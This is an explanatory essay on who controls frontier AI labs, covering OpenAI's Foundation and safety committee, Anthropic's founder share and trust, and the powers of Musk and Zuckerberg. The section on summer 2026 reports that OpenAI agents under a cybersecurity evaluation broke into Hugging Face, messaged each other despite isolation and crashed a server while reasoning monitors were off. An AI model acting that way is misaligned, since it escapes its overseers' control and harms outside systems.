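OpenAI's directors lawfully dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. Since the company restructured in October 2025, its directors have had some powers their predecessors lacked, including an explicit right to stop the release of a model. But most of them sit on two boards, one of which is supposed to supervise the other.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

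On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the non-profit above it the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

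The Foundation controls the company through separate Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint its directors. It could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board, as Bracy points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). It can also remove directors, although Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, describes that right as non-exclusive. Someone else, presumably the other stockholders, may therefore be able to remove a director too, but only the Foundation could choose the replacement. So no founder or investor can elect a friendlier board to reverse a chief executive's dismissal.

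In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all but Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance". In July two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards, as Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board in September. If nobody has left since June, the Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them make up the company's entire board.

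The Foundation can replace the company's directors, but the two boards share most of their members, so the directors would mostly be deciding whether to replace themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman.

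The directors have two ways to dismiss Altman. If ordinary majority rules apply and everyone votes, five of the nine directors on the company's board could dismiss him. Alternatively, six of the Foundation's eleven directors could replace the company's board with people willing to dismiss him. If Kolter and Christiano were among the six, only four of the nine directors who sit on both boards would have to agree. This second route would be slower, and Altman would probably hear of it because he also sits on the Foundation's board.

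### What California and Delaware demanded

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both officials obtained commitments in return for not objecting. California's are in a signed memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025), and Delaware's are in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

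The most important commitment requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. This suspends the balancing duty that directors of a public benefit corporation usually have. A director who fears that a model will help criminals attack hospitals can therefore vote to delay it without weighing the lost revenue. But Bracy notes that the company's charter doesn't define "safety and security", so directors could disagree about which decisions the rule covers.

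Other conditions protect the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or create new shares that can elect directors. The Foundation may give up its Class N shares, but it must tell California at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or any material weakening of those shares' rights. The memorandum doesn't require California's consent, but three weeks could be enough time for the state to go to court.

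OpenAI also promised a majority of independent directors, an annual public report on its mission, and regular meetings with California's attorney general. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. The company's own chief compliance officer helps provide this training.

A less prominent condition that could help the directors most requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and research it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Its directors could use this condition to get their own engineers and auditors without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

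### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous models. OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capabilities until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capabilities also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, first assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Management can approve or reject its advice, and Altman or someone designated to act for him makes the final decision, according to Stokel-Walker. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can demand more safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

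OpenAI's model Astra was the first to reach the higher threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated it Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, the advisory group would recommend safeguards for such a model, Altman or his delegate would accept or reject them, and the committee could then intervene. OpenAI began releasing Astra within days of the rating.

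The committee had a poor standard for making that decision. The framework dates from April 2025 and doesn't mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had intended to update it before any model became Critical, but had not done so by the time Astra reached that level, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The campaigners complain that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it should have been following a standard written in advance.

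The committee has used its authority, though. Kolter, who chairs it, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had resisted. Kolter has an interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he was under oath and company records could prove him wrong. If he is right, management obeyed two unwelcome orders, which is good evidence that the committee works. His testimony doesn't establish which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

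Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees but cannot vote. He must receive the information the company's directors regularly get, and anything else they get about safety. According to OpenAI's announcement, Altman was a member of the safety committee when Kolter joined it in 2024. Altman left that September, which removed an obvious conflict of interest, because the committee reviews decisions that are ultimately his.

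Its remaining weakness is that it depends on management. The advisory group's members work for the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to supervise the company, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, but the description is still odd because the Foundation has the final say on releases.

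The Preparedness Framework may also be hard to enforce in court. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with California's SB 53 and European rules. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version, because it mostly covers models released outside the company and makes outside testing optional. OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking the newer framework, but it might not be for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

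### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee's right to stop releases was little use because OpenAI was still testing the models behind the agents. The committee's mandate also covers development, so it could have ordered changes to the tests, but only if it had known about the danger.

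Some employees had seen signs of it. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from published accounts, including OpenAI's own. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the evaluations. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

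The directors' part is much less clear. OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the warnings in June and July. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. If the committee knew about the warnings and let the tests continue, it made a bad decision. If nobody told it, it was cut off from information about one of the most serious safety problems the company had faced, even if it was reviewing releases well.

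In August, management responded by pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success, and beginning another version of the Preparedness Framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. It restarted the run on 28 August. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

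On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation were among those dismissed. The three answered the allegations in a public letter, and OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. The company said the employees had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. The timing alone doesn't prove retaliation, but a committee overseeing an investigation should hear from anyone dismissed after working on it, without management present.

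California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The warnings of 27 June and 4 July give some support to the claim that employees could have foreseen the attack. Whether directors could have foreseen it depends on what they were told and what they asked. The lawsuit might establish this if it brings out the committee's papers, much as Musk's lawsuit brought out the events of 2023.

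Two days later OpenAI published its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. It describes several layers of protection: sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further safeguards against misuse once customers have it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, and accepts that sandboxes alone could not contain its most capable models. OpenAI has also given outside evaluators access. These measures address real failures, since the monitors that read a model's written reasoning had not been running on the tests in question. But management operates them, so the committee still needs its own way to check that they work.

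### A director who disagrees in public

Christiano was one of the safety researchers OpenAI's directors considered in 2023. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and safety committee in September 2026 and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises a US government centre that tests AI models, but he will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

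His appointment appears to meet the attorneys general's requirement that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. The requirement in California's memorandum is for a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but a newcomer with no vote at the company serves the purpose at least as well.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs. He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour that people outside the company could verify.

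In November he went further, telling a lecture audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely way most of them would die (Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he wanted labs to stop some of their work on algorithms "right now".

When Toner criticised OpenAI in an article in 2023, Altman tried to remove her from the board. Christiano's criticism is much harsher, and the board appointed him after he had made his general view plain. Taylor welcomed his technical judgment, and the Foundation said in its announcement that governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". But he has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board and none at the company. To stop work on algorithms, a majority of the safety committee would have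 to agree that stopping counts as a safety measure, and management would then have to obey.

### Brockman's authority and the staff revolt

Brockman is still OpenAI's president but no longer a director, and his authority has grown since 2023. In August 2026 he told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at OpenAI was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. Dresser, who used to run the messaging company Slack, had held the job for eight months.

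This is not evidence that Brockman bypassed the directors. As the Disney case showed, a board can leave the dismissal of other officers to its chief executive, who may rely on a president. But directors who focus on Altman could miss decisions that Brockman is really making. The Preparedness Framework lets someone other than the chief executive decide on a release, so the safety committee should at least know who decided on each one.

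Staff have had more visible success in restraining Brockman. He and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, 2026). Some OpenAI researchers criticised the fund openly. Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026) uses internal messages to describe the dispute. By the end of September Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (quoted in Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026).

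Brockman donated his own money, so the directors had no obvious power to stop him. They could have told him that the donation embarrassed the company, much as the 2023 directors persuaded Altman not to fund Will Hurd's campaign, but this time employees made the objection that worked.

Researchers have also influenced company policy, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). They say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. They have power because their skills are scarce, and labs have offered the most sought-after scientists pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy. People close to the companies told Curi that executives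 were adapting to a political backlash against AI, which may have mattered as much as pressure from staff.

Employees currently seem to restrain OpenAI's executives more than the directors do on political questions. The evidence suggests that the directors have restrained them more on releases, where they obtained two formal delays. The comparison is uneven because staff argue on social media, while the committee's interventions became public only when Kolter had to testify.

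Employees are also a less dependable check. A few star researchers have most of the leverage, and the October dismissals show that others can lose their jobs. Staff have no right to see the board's papers and no duty to the public. They also own shares, and a long delay could lower their value. People who will fight an executive over a donation may therefore still back management, as they did in 2023.

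### What has changed since 2023

The new structure repairs the board's formal weaknesses better than its informal ones.

| Weakness in 2023 | Position in late 2026 | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|
| A small board, with Altman and Brockman holding two of six seats | Eleven Foundation directors, and Altman is the only executive among them | Yes |
| Directors learned of ChatGPT's release from social media | A committee reviews releases and can stop them | Largely |
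| Directors could not agree to appoint a safety specialist | Kolter and Christiano sit on the safety committee | Yes |
| Directors depended on a few executives for information | Kolter has a right to the company board's information, but the Foundation has no known oversight staff | Partly |
| Directors relied on untested evidence | They can demand staff and resources to investigate | Only if they use the power |
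| No successor had agreed to defend the dismissal | No public sign of one, though boards usually keep such plans private | Unknown |
| Staff and investors could make the company unworkable | They still can | No |

The rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions would have given the 2023 board limited help, because the board said it dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, not over product safety. If today's company directors dismissed him for the same reason, they would probably have to consider the stockholders' interests too, unless he had misled them about safety. The same nine people, acting as the Foundation's directors, would owe their duties to the charity and its mission, so they might have to answer the same question differently in each role.

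Financial ties could also make directors hesitate. Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and Not For Private Gain argues that most directors have business interests that could affect their judgment. The board itself decides which of its members count as independent. A director whose business relies on OpenAI has more to lose in a fight with its management, though these ties don't prove that anyone has voted badly.

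The directors could reduce several of these weaknesses without confronting Altman. They could give the safety committee its own engineers and lawyer, and order management to report every serious incident to it within a day, including those in internal tests. They could also publish the committee's definition of "safety and security". If they later had to dismiss him, they would have evidence the board had tested for itself, and staff who already knew how the board worked.

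### What a listing would change

OpenAI may list its shares as soon as 2027. New shareholders could not appoint its directors, because only the Foundation has that power. OpenAI would therefore probably qualify as a controlled company, which can opt out of some stock-exchange rules on independent directors. The attorneys general's conditions would fill much of that gap, since they require a majority of independent directors and independent committees for audit, pay and nominations.

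Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will remain in force after a listing. Bracy's coalition of more than 50 organisations has asked the securities regulator to make OpenAI disclose how its structure could hurt investors. More disclosure would also help the public, but the rule that companies must report when directors resign over disagreements might not cover Kolter or Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board.

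A listing would also make the financial effect of every intervention immediately visible. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. If stopping a release made the shares fall by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion on paper, twenty times the minimum it had planned to spend in a year. Its directors are supposed to ignore such losses when they make decisions about safety. Selling part of the stake would make that easier without reducing the Foundation's control.

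A stock market listing could give staff less reason to oppose a dismissal, though perhaps not at first. The 2023 dismissal threatened a single share sale that many employees were counting on. In a listed company they could sell on almost any trading day, so a dismissal would lower the price they received but wouldn't stop them from selling. But new listings usually bar employees from selling for the first few months, and if the board dismissed Altman during that period, staff would have as much reason to want him back as they did in 2023.

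## Who can overrule the people who run Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Google's AI lab?

If OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman again, no shareholder could elect a new board to bring him back. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg can replace the directors. SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Elon Musk, and Anthropic has divided control between its founders and a group of trustees. Google's AI lab is part of a much larger company, whose managers can replace the lab's head much as they would any other executive.

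### Anthropic's Class F share

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, describes five classes of stock. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same financial rights but normally no votes. The other three classes carry no right to profits and exist only to give particular groups a say.

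One of these, Class F, is a single share that always has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. A majority of the seven decides how to vote the share, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders combined (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

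Ordinary supervoting shares would have been a poor fit because the founders own so little of Anthropic. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, or roughly 10% of the company for all seven combined. At ten votes a share, that would be just enough for a majority. But the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2%. They would need more than 49 votes a share to keep control. The Class F share avoids this problem because its votes don't depend on how much the founders own, and issuing new stock doesn't dilute them.

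If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders back a proposal by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes add about 30 percentage points in favour and 20 against, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total vote. The seven founders can't tie unless someone abstains, so this rule will probably matter more after a founder leaves.

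The share expires if Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Founders can lose their membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters article. The founders' successors also count towards the minimum, according to the same article, so the share could last longer. If membership fell to three, two people would control 50.1% of the votes.

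Public shareholders would still not control Anthropic after the share expired. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep choosing most of the directors, because its own special share, Class T, has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms. Shareholders therefore could not replace all the remaining directors at one annual meeting.

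### If the trust wanted Amodei removed

The trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Class F and Class A holders elect the other three, who include both Amodeis, so the founders effectively choose those three. According to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves.

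If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei while all seven founders wanted him to stay, the trustees would first have to persuade the four directors they elected. If all four agreed, the board could dismiss him by four votes to three, assuming ordinary majority rules apply. If one refused, the vote would fail, but the trust could replace that director.

A single vacancy among the trust's four seats on Anthropic's board would be enough to protect Amodei, the chief executive, from dismissal. In early October, one of those seats had been vacant since a resignation in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If the board had voted then, the trust's three directors could only have tied the vote. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei surely would have had one in a vote on his own job, but a tied motion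 to dismiss him would have failed anyway. The trust therefore needs to fill its seats before a dispute begins.

After losing the vote, the founders could not use the Class F share to remove the trust's directors, but they could use it to keep Amodei on the board, where he would help supervise his successor. He might also remain one of the seven people controlling the share, unless the circumstances of his dismissal met the definition of "cause". If he did not, the other six would still hold 50.1% of the votes.

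Employees' votes may be the strongest formal means Anthropic's founders have of overruling the trust. Staff other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares before the listing as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that reading is right, employees in a revolt could help the founders lawfully change the balance of power, as well as threaten to resign en masse.

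They would also have plenty of informal control. Several of the founders run essential parts of the company, and the group left OpenAI together in 2020. If six of them threatened to follow Amodei out, the trust's directors would face much the same problem as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, at a company many times larger. So the trust can probably get Amodei dismissed if its directors are willing, but the dismissal would last only if people who have worked with him for years supported it, or at least accepted it.

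### Stewards of the mission

Anthropic defends this arrangement by arguing that investors might otherwise push it to put profit ahead of safety. It calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. For example, it says it gave up revenue by limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and by choosing not to develop image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety.

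These examples show some willingness to forgo sales, but Anthropic did all this before the Class F share existed, and the trust already prevents investors from electing most of the board. The new share mainly gives the founders the other three seats and control of general shareholder votes. That could stop an outside group from forcing a merger or winning board seats, which matters to a company worried about its technology falling into the wrong hands. It equally protects the founders from shareholders who think they are neglecting safety.

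The trust is supposed to provide the independent check. Its trustees have no shares, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The current four are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat is empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left in August to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

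Trustees who can expect well-paid jobs at the company they oversee have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though Cuéllar's move doesn't prove that he was lenient as a trustee. A ban on joining the company for two years after leaving the trust would remove most of that incentive. Trustees already receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to a person cited in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). That pay makes serious oversight more feasible, but it is also income they could lose.

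Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought might help preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He also found no explicit rule in the prospectus that gives the board the final say on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

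Outsiders have struggled to check the trust's rules. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the provisions governing the trust were still undisclosed. Loops inferred from the charter that the trust had also signed a voting agreement, which might restrict whom it can appoint. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the trust's provisions and any voting agreement in full.

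Mowshowitz doubts the trust for a different reason, calling it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A trustee can be independent and still not know which questions to ask about a model. The board has a safety and risk committee, but its members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, are not AI researchers. Anthropic has also used its status as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, so she helps choose people who will supervise her brother.

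These criticisms are about how the founders have arranged their power. They don't include a claim that the chief executive misled his directors, as Altman was accused of doing. But most of the accusations against Altman became public only after a dismissal and a lawsuit, so the lack of similar public accusations at Anthropic is weak evidence about what happens in its boardroom.

### Why SpaceX's board can't dismiss Musk

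Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, and SpaceX, his rocket company, took it over in February 2026. Weinberg and Pau report that SpaceX gave Musk supervoting shares before it listed that June. Only holders of those shares can vote to remove him, and he holds most of them.

This protects Musk better than a simple majority of the votes would. A founder with 53% of all votes can lose control if the company issues more shares or he sells some of his own. Musk can be safe from removal with a much smaller share of the total vote, as long as he keeps a majority of the one class whose votes count for removal. Directors at most companies can at least dismiss a founder and force him to replace them, but SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk. They can still refuse to approve a transaction that needs their consent, ask for information, or resign.

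Shareholders who think Musk has harmed SpaceX could try to sue. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, about two weeks after McCormick cancelled his Tesla pay plan, and Texas has since made such lawsuits harder. Before suing on the company's behalf, a shareholder must ask the board in writing to act, even if the directors are compromised in ways that would excuse this step in Delaware. The shareholder must then usually wait 90 days, unless the board refuses sooner.

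SB 29, a Texas law passed in 2025, also lets listed companies write into their rules a minimum shareholding, of up to 3%, for bringing a claim on the company's behalf. Shareholders can combine their shares to reach it. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion, whereas Richard Tornetta, who challenged Musk's pay at Tesla, owned nine shares.

Shareholders who meet these conditions must still overcome the business judgment rule in Texas's statute. They must prove that a director or officer breached a duty, and that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. They must set out the facts in detail at the start of the lawsuit. The same law generally excludes emails, text messages and social media posts from the records shareholders may inspect, unless the message itself carries out a corporate action.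 This could make the facts hard to find, because executives often explain their reasons in messages rather than in minutes.

Supporters of the Texas law argue that it protects companies from lawyers who bring weak cases hoping for a settlement. Investors in SpaceX could also read about Musk's powers before they bought its shares, though that does not help outsiders whom its AI might harm.

### The fight for control of OpenAI in 2017

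Musk's fellow founders at OpenAI worried about his wish for control long before he started xAI. In 2017, they were discussing a for-profit company to raise the money OpenAI needed for computers. OpenAI says Musk demanded majority equity, control and the post of chief executive.

Emails that came out through Musk's later lawsuit show that on 13 September 2017 he proposed letting first-round investors, mostly himself, appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, because he wanted the board to grow to about 12 people.

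Musk would have filled four of the 12 seats, which is short of a majority. But he also proposed that each new director should need the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have blocked an appointment. His control might well have been temporary, as he said, but his appointees could have prolonged it by blocking new directors.

A week later Sutskever replied, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. Musk had said he didn't want such control, but Sutskever thought the negotiations had shown how important it was to him. Musk had often warned that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship. Sutskever shared that worry and told Musk it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator".

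In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman also questioned Altman's motives. They wrote that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his reasons kept changing. Musk replied that he'd had enough. He told them either to do something on their own or to continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding it until they had firmly committed to stay. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

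This is good evidence of what the founders feared, because they wrote it at the time and sent it to Musk, but weaker evidence of what he would have done with the control he wanted. His position at SpaceX is now stronger than the one he asked for in 2017, because nobody else's appointees can ever vote him out.

### Changes to Grok

Musk has publicly criticised answers from Grok, the xAI chatbot available on his social network X, and promised to change them. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation. Musk called the response "idiotic" and said he would fix it in the morning. According to a *New York Times* report that September, Grok's answer the next day was low fertility, which Musk has long worried about.

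The newspaper also asked several versions of Grok a standard set of political questions. It found that updates that summer had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. The mixed result counts against the idea that Musk simply installed his own opinions. Still, his public promise and the change a day later are fairly strong evidence that his personal reaction could quickly affect what millions of people read.

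Other incidents are harder to connect to Musk. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's instructions, said the change had broken its internal policies, and began publishing the instructions. It did not name the person responsible. That July, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, had reasoned that it should find out what xAI or Musk thought. The company then changed the instructions to stop this.

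Musk says he wants Grok to seek the truth as far as possible, and he has described some of his changes as corrections of political bias. A chief executive may normally decide how a product behaves, so none of this shows that he exceeded his authority or deceived the directors of SpaceX, which didn't yet own xAI. The bigger concern is that if one person can change a widely used chatbot overnight, outsiders depend on that person's judgment and on whatever instructions the company chooses to publish. Those instructions can't reveal everything, because a developer can also change a model's behaviour through training.

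### Meta's votes without ownership

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 61% of its votes. Meta's directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them. The head of any AI team at Meta ultimately answers to him, and he told an audience in 2025, "I basically don't believe in delegation" (quoted in Libbey, 2026, *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote*).

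On 20 October 2026, Zuckerberg used those votes to change Meta's charter. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), companies in his and his wife's holdings approved the change by written consent, without a shareholder meeting. They held 56.1% of the votes, so other shareholders could not have changed the result.

The change, due to take effect on 19 January 2027, creates non-voting Class C shares. Every shareholder will receive one for each share they already own. Libbey writes that Zuckerberg can sell up to a fifth of his new shares without reducing his voting control. If a Class C share is worth about as much as a voting share, selling that fifth would cut his total stake by a tenth, from about 13% of the company to 11.7%.

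Meta says it could use the new nonvoting shares to raise capital and pay employees. *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) adds acquisitions and hiring AI researchers to those uses. Meta could already do much of this with ordinary voting shares. If there are 100 votes and Zuckerberg holds 60.6, Meta can issue another 21 before his share falls to half. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that this gave Meta room to raise about $700 billion. That seems ample, although *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) suggests that AI spending could eventually use up much of it.

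Zuckerberg also had personal reasons to want the new shares. California was considering a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, and he told directors he might leave the state. Non-voting shares would let him pay a large tax bill without giving up control. Voters rejected the tax in November, but Meta kept the plan.

A special committee of independent directors negotiated with him and asked for limits on his authority, including terms that would eventually have ended his extra voting power. He refused, and the committee then unanimously recommended the plan. These directors did more than Tesla's had over Musk's pay, because they at least bargained against the chief executive. But a Delaware company can't amend its charter in this way unless the board approves the amendment first, so the committee had a real veto, and it gave that up without getting the most important limit.

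Shareholders tried to stop a very similar plan in 2016. Disinterested investors holding more than 70% of that group's shares opposed it, but Zuckerberg's votes carried it. The company dropped the plan in September 2017, five days before a trial. This time, union pension funds and other investors have filed a proposed class action in Delaware against him and the directors (Law360, *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*). They allege that he "has always been fixated with his control" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). The trial is due in April (Scott, 2026, *April Delaware Trial Will Decide*). If neither date changes, the shares will exist before the trial, which would make the plan harder to undo.

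### Training on pirated books

The most specific allegation about Zuckerberg's personal role in AI comes from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case that the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors began in 2023. They accused Meta of training its Llama models on books from LibGen, an online library of pirated works.

Authors suing Meta cited an internal memo in filings that became public in January 2025. According to the memo, Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen "after escalation to MZ", meaning Mark Zuckerberg. The filings also quoted employees who called LibGen a dataset "we know to be pirated" and warned that using it might weaken Meta's position with regulators. If the memo is accurate, the decision reached Zuckerberg after staff had raised the legal risk.

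Zuckerberg said in his deposition that he hadn't really heard of LibGen. His testimony and the memo may both be accurate if someone described the dataset to him without naming it, or if colleagues recorded a less definite response as his approval. The memo is good evidence that staff believed they had his permission, but it doesn't establish what they told him.

Meta's main defence was that training on the books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on this point, but stressed that he was not declaring its conduct lawful in general. He said the authors had made the wrong arguments and had failed to show that the models harmed the market for their books. A separate claim, that Meta had distributed pirated copies while downloading them, remained.

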